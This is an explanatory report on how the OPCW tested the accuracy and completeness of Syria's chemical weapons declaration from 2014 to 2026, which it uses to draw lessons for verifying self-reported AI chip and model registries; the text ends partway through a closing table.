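# The OPCW Declaration Assessment Team, Syria's incomplete chemical weapons declaration, and what they teach about AI registries

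## What Syria had to declare, and what an AI registry would ask for

The Declaration Assessment Team was a group of experts at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The team began checking Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons programme in April 2014, and a new unit, the Office of Special Missions, took over in June 2025. Neither ever found the declaration accurate and complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026, some seventeen months after the fall of the Assad government. Researchers in AI governance have proposed registries to which companies or governments would report their AI chips, data centres and models. Whoever runs such a registry would have to check a list that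 somebody else wrote, as the OPCW did in Syria.

### How the Convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 member states in December 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under its system of control, a state first declares what it has. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff of inspectors and other experts under a Director-General, then verifies the declaration. Finally, the Executive Council, a governing body of 41 member states elected for two-year terms, decides what to do about any problem.

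Article III of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* gives a new member 30 days to submit its initial declaration. The state must give the location, total quantity and detailed inventory of its chemical weapons, along with a general plan for destroying them. It must also list every production facility it has had since 1 January 1946, every transfer or receipt of chemical weapons since then, and the laboratories and test sites it built or used mainly to develop such weapons. It may leave out weapons that it buried before 1977 and never dug up. For each store, the OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the treaty's annex on verification, requires the name, the geographical coordinates and a site diagram showing the bunkers.

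After submitting its declaration, the state must immediately open the declared weapons and production facilities to inspectors. If it later discovers more weapons, it must report those too. If the Secretariat has doubts, it first consults the state, and it must inform the Council if the consultations fail. The Council can then ask the state to fix the problem by a deadline. If the state misses the deadline, the conference of all member states can suspend some of its rights, and grave cases go to the United Nations. Member states judge compliance based on what the inspectors report, and the Council needs a two-thirds majority to act on matters of substance.

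### Accurate and complete

Under the OPCW's standard, an initial declaration must be "accurate and complete", which means that every entry is true and nothing required is missing.

A hypothetical state declares ten stores of mustard agent and hides an eleventh in a warehouse. Inspectors visit the ten declared stores, count the drums, sample the contents and find everything as described. The declaration is accurate about those ten stores, but the visits could not have revealed the eleventh. A government hiding one store has every reason to keep the other ten in order, just as an honest government would.

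Completeness is harder to prove because it is a claim about every place that wasn't declared. Suppose the eleventh store, if there is one, could be in any of 1,000 buildings, and the inspectors start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it exists. They search 100 of the buildings at random, thoroughly, and find nothing. The search had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the store if it existed, so the probability that it exists falls to about 47% (0.45 divided by 0.95). To get it below 5%, they would have to search about 950 buildings without finding it. But a single find would prove the declaration incomplete. Real inspectors do better than this because they can use records, samples, interviews and intelligence to decide where to look, and much of the team's later work in Syria consisted of gathering such clues.

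The Convention's routine tools mostly serve the easier of the two tasks. Inspectors regularly visit declared sites to "verify the accuracy of submitted declarations", according to an OPCW background paper that WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) reprints for students. *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (Trapp, 2015), an outside consultant's review commissioned by the OPCW, likewise described the routine approach as starting from a state's declaration.

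The treaty allows challenge inspections at places a state has not declared. Any member state can request one anywhere on another member's territory to settle a question about possible non-compliance. The inspected state can get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border. It must let the team in, but it may shield sensitive equipment and data unrelated to the treaty. The Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members (31 of 41) vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. The two states in dispute do not vote.

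The challenge inspection is a strong power on paper, but as of July 2025 no member had requested one since the Convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked the Secretariat for ad hoc missions, in Syria and elsewhere. The rules may put some governments off. The Secretariat cannot start a challenge inspection on its own suspicion, so a government has to make the accusation and set out the information behind its concern. After the inspection, the Council reviews whether that government abused its right, and can consider making it bear some of the cost.

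### Syria joins, and declares

Syria joined the Convention under threat of attack. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack struck Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. The United States put the dead at more than 1,400 and threatened air strikes, according to Al Arabiya's *Syria submits further details of its chemical arms program* (2013). The OPCW (2014) reported that a United Nations team, which included inspectors from the Secretariat, had concluded that chemical weapons were used in Syria. Russia and the United States agreed on a framework for eliminating the Syrian programme, and on 14 September Syria deposited its instrument of accession. On 27 September, the Executive Council adopted a decision based on the framework, with deadlines, which the UN Security Council endorsed the same day in resolution 2118.

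The Council gave Syria until the middle of 2014 to destroy its stocks, during a civil war, whereas the Convention's original members had ten years. Syria made a first disclosure on 19 September, added to it on 4 October and submitted its formal initial declaration on 23 October. Trapp noted that, at Syria's request, some of the first OPCW staff to arrive in the country helped its officials prepare the documents.

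The figures below come from the OPCW Director-General's first monthly report on Syria, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2013). The Convention defines Category 1 as weapons made from the chemicals it controls most tightly, along with the components of those weapons, and Category 2 as weapons made from other chemicals.

| What Syria declared in October 2013 | Amount |
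|---|---|
| Production facilities, including fixed filling plants | 18 |
| Mobile units for filling munitions | 8 |
| Storage facilities | 12 |
| Other facilities related to chemical weapons | 3 |
| All facilities | 41, at 23 sites |
| Category 1 chemical weapons | about 1,000 tonnes |
| Category 2 chemical weapons | about 290 tonnes |
| Unfilled chemical munitions | about 1,230 |

The OPCW counted the mobile units as production facilities, bringing the total to 26, though later reports give 27. Most of the Category 1 material was components for binary weapons, in which two chemicals are kept apart until shortly before use and then react to form the agent. One of these components was DF, a key ingredient of sarin. Syria also held mustard agent. It named four warfare agents at first and added a fifth after talks with the OPCW, according to *Five years on, inspectors still doubt that Syria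 has disclosed all its chemical weapons*, an article on Al-Bab, a website about the Middle East.

There were reasons at the time to think the declaration was candid. French intelligence had estimated the arsenal at more than 1,000 tons of agents and precursors, and Syria declared close to 1,300. *Syria's CW declaration*, on the chemical weapons blog The Trench, called the declaration a third larger than assumed. By 22 October inspectors had visited 37 of the 41 facilities, and their findings corroborated Syria's account. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission's *OPCW completes first round of verification activities in Syria* (2013) reported that by 27 October they had covered 21 of the 23 sites, and that the last two were too dangerous to reach. The OPCW also corrected two errors in the September disclosure, in which Syria had counted one production facility twice and listed a store that turned out to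 be empty.

Nearly all of this bears on the accuracy of Syria's list. The visits were to places on the list, and the two corrections removed entries from it. Only the intelligence estimate came from outside the list, and it was rough. A government can declare more than a foreign estimate of its total stock and still hold something back, particularly when the estimate has no upper limit. Defense One's *How Many Chemical Weapons Sites Does Syria Have?* (2013), citing the New York Times, noted that in mid-autumn 2013 it was still unclear whether Syria had more than the 23 sites.

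### What the declaration achieved

Although incomplete, Syria's declaration led to the destruction of a large quantity of chemicals. Danish and Norwegian cargo ships carried them out of the country, an operation that Trapp recorded as complete by mid-August 2014, a few weeks past the deadline. Crews in an Italian port transferred the mustard agent and the DF to an American ship, the Cape Ray, where a portable plant broke them down at sea by reacting them with water (hydrolysis). Commercial plants in Britain, Finland and the United States destroyed most of the rest, and a German facility treated the liquid waste from the mustard agent. By September 2015, thirty governments and the European Union had paid just over €50 million into the OPCW's main trust fund for the work.

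The production facilities took longer to destroy. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 13 production, mixing and filling facilities by September 2014, when the joint OPCW-UN mission closed. They have since verified the destruction of all 27 that Syria declared. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have also been destroyed.

Syria gave up a large stock of chemical weapons, equal to more than two fifths of the 2,977 tonnes whose destruction the OPCW verified in Libya, Russia and the United States combined in 2013. It did so during a war in which its army could otherwise have used them. Trapp called the operation a success for the OPCW and the international community at large, and that was fair on the evidence available in 2015.

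The score of 27 out of 27 counts only the facilities Syria declared, as Al-Bab pointed out. If Syria had listed 20 facilities and hidden the other seven, the score would still have been perfect. SIPRI wrote that the declared programme "was thought to have been eliminated" by 2016, but by then the team had already spent two years asking what else there was.

### Two kinds of AI registry

Proposed AI registries would list either computing hardware or AI models. A compute registry lists AI chips or data centres, with their owners, locations and sometimes their use ("compute" means computing power). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a version in which each high-performance chip would have an entry with its serial number, successive owners, location, transfers and declared purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a similar record that would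 follow the chip from fabrication to destruction. A coarser version would work by data centre. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, suggest that governments could require developers to document how much compute they use, who provides it and where the clusters are. A model registry lists AI models, with facts that the developer reports. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, propose that developers file an entry before they release a model to the public and confirm or update it twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, the compute and data used to train it, the results of the developer's own evaluations and the security measures that protect it.

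Syrian officials wrote the declaration that the OPCW had to check, and an AI registry would also rely on self-reporting. Developers would report on their own models and, in many designs, owners would report on their own chips. Unlike chemical weapons, AI chips are lawful to own, and most of the companies filing entries would have nothing like the Assad government's reasons to lie. A regulator can check an entry, for instance by visiting the data centre and counting the chips, but it has no address to visit if nobody reported the data centre.

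*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in nearly the same way as the OPCW's phrase does. It proposes verifying that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the declaring party claims, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task requires accounting for all the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Hidden capacity, meaning chips or data centres that should be in a registry but are not, is the AI counterpart of the eleventh store.

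*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to establish where the chips are at the start. Owners could report what they have and inspectors could then count it, which is the arrangement used in Syria. Or monitors could watch the fabrication plants and record each new chip before its buyer could leave it out of a declaration, an option that Syria's decades-old weapons programme did not offer.

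## How the team tested the declaration, 2014–2024

By April 2014 the Secretariat had found enough gaps and discrepancies in Syria's declaration that the Director-General set up the Declaration Assessment Team, a group of Secretariat experts from several disciplines, to pursue them. According to the OPCW's web page *Declaration Assessment Team*, the team was to verify whether Syria's declarations were accurate and complete, and its work covered four decades of activity at dozens of locations. The team's reports were not public (Horner 2016, *Syrian Chemical Arms Still Seen as Issue*). Much of what outsiders know about them comes from the Director-General's short summaries and from journalists who saw a confidential report.

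The team formally had wide access. Resolution 2118 required Syria to let OPCW personnel inspect "any and all sites" and to give them access to people important to their work. Day to day, the team dealt with the Syrian National Authority, the government's point of contact with the OPCW. It worked under ground rules that the OPCW had agreed with the Syrian foreign ministry, according to The Century Foundation, an American think tank.

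Other OPCW units investigated attacks. The Fact-Finding Mission established whether someone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in a particular incident. After a decision by member states in June 2018, the Investigation and Identification Team tried to establish who was responsible. A news item from UN Geneva (2021) wrongly gave the Fact-Finding Mission's job to the Declaration Assessment Team. The Investigation and Identification Team's first report (OPCW, 2020) describes how it worked from witnesses, videos, satellite images and fragments without entering Syria, which refused to recognise it. The Declaration Assessment Team could visit sites and question officials, but it depended on the government whose declaration it was testing.

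### Records and material balance

A material balance compares what a state made or acquired with what it declared, used and destroyed. If the two sides differ, something is missing from the account. The most detailed public example concerns sulfur mustard, a blistering agent. The figures come from a confidential 75-page team report that Colum Lynch of *Foreign Policy* magazine obtained in 2016. Lynch reported in *The World May Never Know* that Syria made 385 tonnes of mustard between 2004 and 2007. *هل فعلاً أتلفت سوريا كل أسلحتها* (HuffPost Arabi, 2016), a long Arabic version of his article, gives the rest of the balance.

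| Sulfur mustard | Tonnes | What supports the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Made in 2004–2007 | 385 | The team's confidential report |
| Destroyed by a Syrian military unit in May 2012 | 365 | Syria's word; samples confirmed destruction at four sites, but not the amount |
| Destroyed under international supervision after Syria joined | 20 | Inspectors |
| Left over | 0 | |

The figures add up exactly, but about 95% of the mustard is in the row for destruction that nobody outside Syria witnessed. If the unit had destroyed only nine tenths of what Syria said, 36.5 tonnes would be missing, nearly twice the amount that Syria handed over. Records made at the time could have reduced the uncertainty about how much was destroyed, but Syria told the team in April 2014 that it had destroyed most of the original documents to keep them from rebels. After 25 visits the team had obtained just over 100 documents,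 or two or three for each year of the programme.

The team then compared the 385 tonnes of mustard with the weapons meant to carry it. Syria said it had intended the agent only for Scud missiles, but the 15 it acknowledged could hold five or six tonnes in all, less than 2% of the total. The inspectors also thought mustard better suited to artillery shells and rockets than to medium-range missiles. They concluded that Syria might have left some munitions out of its declaration.

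Syria blamed poor planning and secrecy, saying that the munitions makers had not known how much mustard others were producing. It offered no documents to support this. It later acknowledged filling 113 modified gas cylinders with mustard, and it had also tested at least two aerial bombs filled with the agent. It still denied filling artillery shells or other battlefield munitions.

Charles Duelfer, who had led weapons inspections in Iraq, thought the mismatch justified caution. But he told Lynch that the Syrian producers might simply have made as much mustard as their resources allowed. He recalled that an Iraqi official had claimed to have buried anthrax in the desert and had shown inspectors the place, where they found nothing. Years later the official admitted that he had lied because he had buried it dangerously close to one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and feared execution if Saddam found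 out. Iraq misled inspectors about its programmes, and American intelligence wrongly took this as proof that it was hiding weapons. A balance that doesn't add up, or does so only if inspectors take the government's word, is evidence that the account is unreliable, but it doesn't show how much is hidden, if anything.

Syria's other explanations were harder to believe. Officials once said that research had consumed 70 tonnes of mustard and 15 tonnes of nerve agent. Al-Bab's *'Outstanding issues' fuel suspicion that Syria is hiding chemical weapons* pointed out that research needs only tiny amounts. The 70 tonnes are also hard to reconcile with the balance above, where the 365 tonnes and the 20 tonnes already account for all 385. Unless the claims overlap, Syria either made more mustard in other years or changed its story.

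Munitions posed a similar problem. Syria stated that it had converted 2,000 chemical aerial bombs (Al-Bab calls them shells) into conventional ones and used them before it joined the Convention. The inspectors doubted this because the conversion would hardly have been worth the effort and expense. Without relevant documents or physical evidence, the Secretariat could not verify that Syria had converted and used them all.

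The investigation of attacks produced evidence that the balance could not. The OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all Syria's declared chemical weapons by January 2016. Yet its attack investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian jet dropped a sarin bomb on the town of Ltamenah on 24 March 2017. They identified the bomb as an M4000, one of two Syrian-made types adapted for chemical use. Part of their case rested on a metal fragment that reached the OPCW almost eleven months after the attack, although they reconstructed its path using videos and interviews. If they were right, Syria had either kept sarin or its ingredients outside the declared stock or made more after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether or not the bomb was one of the 2,000.

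### Interviews and technical meetings

By its 25th visit, the team had held more than 150 technical meetings, where it presented its findings to experts from the Syrian National Authority and asked for explanations. It had also held more than 70 interviews with people who had worked directly or indirectly in the programme. At talks in The Hague in March 2019, the two sides went through all the outstanding issues, regrouped them and drew up an action plan for each.

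The team could compare the explanations from these conversations with samples, documents and earlier answers. The OPCW's *Conclusions on the Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2016) reported that the Secretariat had verified some of what Syria told it. In many instances, however, Syria's later information considerably changed an earlier account or raised new questions, and sometimes it contradicted what Syria had said before. The number of outstanding issues had risen steadily since the work began.

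When an official gives two incompatible accounts, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. The team also lacked access to the programme's senior leaders, who were best placed to describe its full extent. A technician may know what happened in one building but not whether there were others. In April 2018 the OPCW sent Syria a list of unanswered questions, but after studying the reply three months later it concluded that it had learned nothing substantially new, according to Al-Bab.

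### Samples and site visits

In May 2014 inspectors entered a closely guarded laboratory in Damascus that Western governments had long suspected of developing chemical weapons. Entous and Bendavid described the tour in The Wall Street Journal in 2015. Syrian scientists showed the inspectors test tubes, Bunsen burners and desktop computers, and gave a PowerPoint presentation on medical and agricultural research. A general insisted that the government had nothing to hide.

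The team tested such assurances with chemical samples. It took samples at the sites, sent them to OPCW-approved laboratories, and put the results to Syrian officials. Lynch and Kenner (2016), in *U.S. and Europe Say Assad May Have Kept Some Chemical Weapons*, reported that inspectors had repeatedly found traces of nerve agents in laboratories that Syria insisted had never been part of the programme. The inspectors had also found precursors (ingredients) of the nerve agents soman and VX at several undeclared facilities, two of them on the outskirts of Damascus.

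By mid-2016 the team had collected 122 samples, according to The Tower, an online magazine. The Secretariat reported in 2016 that some results confirmed Syria's declaration but most showed unexpected or undeclared compounds. It judged many of Syria's explanations scientifically or technically implausible.

The samples pointed to possible work on five agents beyond the five that Syria had named by then. Syria admitted research and development on one of these, which left four unexplained in July 2016. The OPCW's *Outcome of Consultations with the Syrian Arab Republic* (2019) records that in April 2019 Syria acknowledged research on some undeclared agents whose traces the team had found in samples taken in 2016. The team knew from the traces which agents to ask about, which it could not have learned from general questions about the programme.

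Sampling also led Syria to declare more locations. Much of the dispute concerned the Scientific Studies and Research Centre (SSRC), a state body whose work included chemical weapons research. Syria had declared only parts of the centre, and the Secretariat concluded in 2016 that Syria should declare all the relevant parts. Earlier visits and sample results led to two rounds of inspections there in 2017, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*. On 30 September that year, Syria declared additional laboratories and rooms at the centre.

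#### Hafir 1 and al-Sayed

Al-Bab summarises Lynch's account of what inspectors found in samples from two underground sites. At Hafir 1, on the outskirts of Damascus, they found sarin in equipment for mixing the agent and loading it into ballistic missiles. They also found signs of sarin in two mobile filling units parked above ground, and traces of VX precursors, although Syria had not at first acknowledged using VX at the site. Lynch described Syrian officials' explanations as evolving and often contradictory.

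Al-Sayed lies about 25 miles west of Homs. Syria said that it had planned to mix sarin and fill munitions there but had never finished the project. Soil samples contained traces of sarin's main ingredients. Over the following months, Syrian officials offered several explanations:

- International sanctions had forced Syria to fit the site with used equipment from other facilities, which had presumably contaminated it.
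- Trucks moving equipment away from the fighting had carried the chemicals in on their tyres.
- A top-secret experiment about ten years earlier, an attempt to combine sarin and VX in one warhead, had failed and caused a large spill.

The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible, and Syria could not produce original documents for the experiment. By claiming a spill, Syria also conceded much of what the team suspected, since this put nerve agents at a site it had described as unfinished. The samples undermined Syria's account of al-Sayed, but traces in soil cannot by themselves establish how much agent was present or whether the work lasted a day or several years.

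The OPCW came to treat this kind of evidence as grounds for serious concern. By 2020 it was disputing Syria's claim that one declared production facility, which the OPCW did not name, had never made chemical weapons. Its review of all the evidence, including samples, indicated that Syria had produced nerve agents there, put them into weapons, or both. The concern later grew to cover two declared sites. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Twenty-Ninth Session* (2024), the Director-General said that full-scale development and production might have taken place there, although Syria maintained that neither site had been active.

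#### Barzah

Inspectors regularly visited two SSRC sites, including Barzah in Damascus, under a separate Executive Council decision of November 2016. During the third round of inspections, in November 2018, they took a sample at Barzah that contained a chemical from Schedule 2, the second of the Convention's three lists of controlled chemicals. Laboratories reported that the chemical could be a breakdown product of one on Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. Syria promised to look into the finding, but two years later it had not provided enough technical information to explain it. The Secretariat was still pursuing the question in November 2024.

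The Barzah result is weaker evidence than the sarin at Hafir 1. The laboratories said only that the chemical could have come from a Schedule 1 substance. American-led air strikes had also disturbed the site in April 2018, and inspectors found building work under way there that autumn. The result justified a question to Syria, but it did not establish that anyone had made a nerve agent at the site. During the ninth round, inspectors also saw a large quantity of a chemical with both civilian and military uses, which raised another question.

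The team also found some things without laboratory analysis. In April 2019, while visiting a declared production facility, it noticed gas cylinders beside a road behind the site. Syrian officials said Syria had already declared them. The Secretariat could not confirm this or establish where the cylinders came from and what they were for, so it opened a new issue. Between 2015 and 2021, the team found other undeclared equipment and items, and the OPCW verified their destruction. Site visits could therefore add to the declaration, but mostly at places the team already had a reason to enter.

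### What Syria came to admit

The OPCW published some totals in November 2024 and others in an undated count made after the team's 25th visit.

| The team's work | Total | Counted |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments to Syria | 28 | November 2024 |
| Amendments to the initial declaration | 20 | November 2024 |
| Technical meetings | more than 150 | after 25 visits |
| Interviews | more than 70 | after 25 visits |
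| Visits to sites and facilities | more than 40 | after 25 visits |
| Samples | more than 160 | after 25 visits |
| Documents from Syria | more than 100 | after 25 visits |

An amendment is a formal addition or correction to the initial declaration. According to the OPCW, the team's work led Syria to declare or otherwise acknowledge:

- one more production facility;
- four more research and development facilities;
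- research on five undeclared chemical warfare agents;
- several thousand undeclared chemical munitions;
- significant amounts of undeclared agents;
- the use of large quantities of precursors and munitions in weapons tests.

The additional production facility probably explains why later reports give 27 facilities rather than 26. The munitions were a bigger change, since Syria had initially declared only about 1,230 unfilled ones. Some omissions may have resulted from poor records or unfamiliarity with the Convention's requirements, as Al-Bab acknowledged, and some of what Syria later admitted to was material it said it had already used up. Still, the original declaration was far from complete, and the team established this without finding a large hidden stock.

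The team's work also settled some questions. During talks in Damascus in September and October 2020, Syria and the Secretariat closed three outstanding issues, according to the United Nations (2021). By November 2024, the Secretariat had resolved seven of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014.

### The limit of the method

The team usually began with a contradiction, such as a production figure that did not match a declared stock or a sample containing an agent that Syria had not listed. The team asked Syria about each one, and a poor answer could lead to more visits and samples. This method worked well for finding errors in what Syria had declared and at places inspectors could reach.

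The team's tests would have worked much less well against a separate, carefully hidden programme. If Syria had made another 30 tonnes of mustard at an undeclared plant, kept separate records and stored the agent at a depot nobody had mentioned, the balance for the known 385 tonnes and the samples from Barzah and al-Sayed would have been the same. An official who knew only the declared programme could have answered every question honestly. The team would have needed a lead from outside, such as a defector, an intelligence report or a fragment from an attack.

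The team kept finding new issues, which gave it reason to suspect that more remained. But a year without new issues would not have shown that none were left, because the team might have run out of leads before finding them all. Even with all 26 issues resolved, the declaration could still have been incomplete.

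## Why most issues stayed open, and what inspectors found after 2024

Since 2014 the Secretariat has raised 26 outstanding issues with Syria and resolved seven of them. The other 19 were still open in September 2026, according to several governments quoted in *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a United Nations Security Council meeting. The numbers were the same in November 2024, just before the Assad government fell. Between those dates, inspectors worked with a cooperative government for about eighteen months and found dozens of undeclared weapons.

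Little is public about the seven resolved issues, except that talks in autumn 2020 closed three of them. The OPCW says the open ones involve large quantities of warfare agents and munitions that may be undeclared or that it could not verify. Two of them concern the two declared sites where the OPCW suspects full-scale production. The Secretariat has also disclosed other unresolved questions about the 2,000 bombs that Syria said it had converted, the controlled chemical at Barzah and the cylinders beside the road.

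By November 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, or nearly three times for every issue resolved. An amendment can correct an entry without resolving the issue behind it. For instance, Syria might add a laboratory to its list without explaining what the staff had made there. The number of open issues is also a poor measure of how much is missing, since one issue may concern a few cylinders and another a whole factory.

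### Lost evidence and a refused visa

Some of the evidence that might have settled the issues disappeared while Syria was responsible for it. In 2015 Syria agreed to keep the remnants of munitions and equipment, but they ended up in a smelter. Inspectors could have counted and identified them to test what Syria said about weapons it no longer had. Syria also moved two gas cylinders linked to an April 2018 chemical attack on the town of Douma, without the OPCW's permission. It later reported that an air strike in 2021 had destroyed them.

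A government with something to hide had good reason to let both losses happen, but war and disorder could also explain either one. An officer might have sold scrap metal without knowing about the agreement, and air strikes did hit Syrian military sites. The agreement makes the first loss harder to excuse, but we can't tell from either loss what inspectors would have learned from the missing items.

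The visits then stopped because Syria refused a visa to one member of the team, and the OPCW would not hold the 25th round of consultations without that person. A senior UN disarmament official told the Security Council that the round took place from 30 October to 5 November 2023, after a gap of more than two and a half years. The OPCW could have kept the talks going by sending a substitute, but that would have let Syria veto individual inspectors, including whoever knew the file best.

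### The deadline of 2020 and the suspension of 2021

By then the Executive Council had already tried setting a deadline. On 9 July 2020, after the OPCW's attack investigators had attributed three attacks in March 2017 to the Syrian air force, it gave Syria 90 days to do three things, which the OPCW set out again in its report of May 2026:

- declare where it had developed, produced and stored the weapons used in those attacks;
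- declare all the chemical weapons it still had, including sarin, its ingredients and any chlorine meant for use as a weapon, along with the related facilities;
- resolve all the outstanding issues in its initial declaration.

Syria had completed none of the three measures by the October deadline. On 21 April 2021 the conference of all member states suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies (OPCW, 2025). Syria remained a member with all its obligations. The conference said it would restore the rights once the Director-General reported that all three measures were complete.

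The penalty was mild compared with what the Assad government risked by complying. To meet the first demand, it would have had to admit carrying out attacks that it denied. The third demand was very ambitious because it gave Syria 90 days to settle questions that six years of talks had left open. Even the government that replaced Assad's, which had every incentive to cooperate, had not closed any of the 19 issues by September 2026. Failing to meet only the third demand would have been weak evidence of bad faith, but Syria also failed to meet the other two, which is stronger evidence because a government should know what weapons it has and where it made them.

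The Assad government maintained that it was cooperating in good faith and that the OPCW's reports were biased. Russia took its side, and in September 2026 the Russian representative was still accusing the Secretariat of politicising the issue and artificially prolonging it for more than ten years. Many of the gaps could also have a more innocent explanation. Syria had run a secret programme for four decades, then fought a civil war, and by its own account had destroyed most of the original documents, so its officials might have given confused answers without hiding anything.

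### What inspectors learned once they had access

The Assad government fell on 8 December 2024, and the Secretariat reminded Syria in writing the next day that its obligations still applied. In February 2025 Fernando Arias became the first Director-General to visit the country, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Inspectors began visiting sites in March, and in October the OPCW opened an office in Syria with rotating staff.

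Syria had declared 26 locations related to chemical weapons (the number of issues was also 26, by coincidence), and the Secretariat had information suggesting that more than 100 others might have been involved, so inspectors had a long list to work through. The OPCW has not named these other places, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them the team already suspected while Assad was in power.

The largest change was in the number of documents. The team had obtained just over 100 in its first 25 visits. Inspectors collected roughly 6,000 from the sites they visited in 2025, and in January 2026 Syria handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syria handed over another three boxes, with more than 7,500 pages, in March. By October Syria put the total at around 100,000 documents,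 according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026), published by SANA, the Syrian state news agency.

These papers weaken the explanation that the records were gone. Syria may still have destroyed most of the originals in or before 2014, since four decades of work could have produced far more paper than this. The OPCW has also not yet reported in detail what the boxes contain. But the old government could have given the team much more than it did, unless its officials had lost track of the papers.

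In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. Four more samples, taken in January 2026, contained a second agent. Samples taken at another location in November 2025 showed signs of nerve agents. By May 2026 the Secretariat had visited more than 20 locations and thought that at least four of them might have to be declared.

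That proportion may not hold for the 100 suspected locations, because inspectors did not choose the sites at random. They expected to find more at some sites than at others, but they put off several of the most promising ones because the roads were unsafe, and went first to places around Damascus that were easier to secure.

Arias told member states in November 2025 that many important parts of the programme had been "deliberately not declared". The published evidence that parts were omitted is stronger than the published evidence that the omissions were deliberate. A buried barrel of agent can show that an entry is missing, but showing that someone decided to leave it out requires documents or testimony. The Secretariat says it has both but has so far published only summaries.

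### The cylinders near Aleppo

In August 2025, weapons experts from the Assad era told the Secretariat about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo and about storage containers for precursors. The cylinders might count as chemical weapons. The Secretariat wanted to visit, but Syria could not guarantee the safety of Secretariat staff, so the two sides postponed the trip. The Secretariat advised Syria to keep everything where it was.

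The inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026 and found 14 large containers, all empty. The cylinders were gone, and the Syrian officials accompanying the team said they did not know where they were. The next day the authorities said the cylinders had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a local scrapyard. At the scrapyard on 29 January, the inspectors saw parts that might have come from gas cylinders. The army opened an investigation, and Syria later sent the OPCW its preliminary findings.

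If this had happened under Assad, it would have looked like concealment. The new government had invited the inspectors in and was handing over boxes of documents, which makes carelessness or theft more likely, though someone at the base could still have been covering something up. The episode is also a reason for some caution about the smelter, because it shows that evidence can disappear in Syria even when the government in Damascus seems to want it kept. Such losses counted against the old government because they came on top of years of contradictory answers.

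### The weapons found in May 2026

In November 2025 Arias described five high-priority locations in the north-west, around Latakia and Tartus, where he expected to find parts of the secret programme. Syria needed months to prepare because the visits required safe roads, medical evacuation plans and, in places, mine clearance. OPCW staff had to leave the country on 17 March 2026, after Iran's war with the United States and Israel began.

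Inspectors returned in the spring, and in early May a team visited several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central areas. It found dozens of bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syrian teams had been searching with the inspectors for months. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said they had located more than 70 munitions as well as raw ingredients for sarin, according to Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*.

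Hammoud (2026), in *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability*, reported for SANA that the bombs were of the type used at Ltamenah in March 2017 and at Khan Shaykhun a month later, and that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. The American representative at the Security Council identified the munitions awaiting destruction as empty M4000 bombs and Volcano rockets. The M4000 is the model that OPCW investigators had identified at Ltamenah. Finding more of these bombs shows that the model existed and that Syria had not declared all of them, but it does not prove who dropped the one at Ltamenah.

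In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage facilities, at Al-Qutayfa and Homs. The new authorities were keeping the finds in these two storage facilities, so they don't count as two more secret depots from the Assad era.

On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* reports that Qatar drafted the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it. As late as May, Syria had completed none of the three measures that the 2021 decision required for restoration. The Council could still restore Syria's rights because member states had agreed in November 2025 to let it decide in light of "any progress made". The restoration therefore rewarded cooperation and does not show that the declaration was complete.

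In August inspectors confirmed that the stored weapons matched Syria's new declarations and verified the destruction of 42 bombs in Category 3, which covers unfilled munitions and equipment for using chemical weapons. It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions. If all 42 were among the 70 or more that Katoub mentioned, about 30 remained. Shatta (2026) reported for SANA, in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, that a Syrian minister announced on 23 November the destruction of a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification. Shatta added that inspections had found undeclared equipment as well as weapons. On 24 November Sabrina Dallafior, Arias's successor as Director-General, spoke of "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical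 Weapons* (2026).

### Which questions the finds answer

The finds show that Syria's declaration was still incomplete after 20 amendments and that the team was right to keep refusing to accept it. They do much less to answer the specific questions that the OPCW has made public.

| Open question | What the finds add |
|---|---|
| Did two declared sites carry out full-scale development and production? | Little directly: the May finds came from undeclared locations, and the newly declared production facility is an additional one. The documents may help. |
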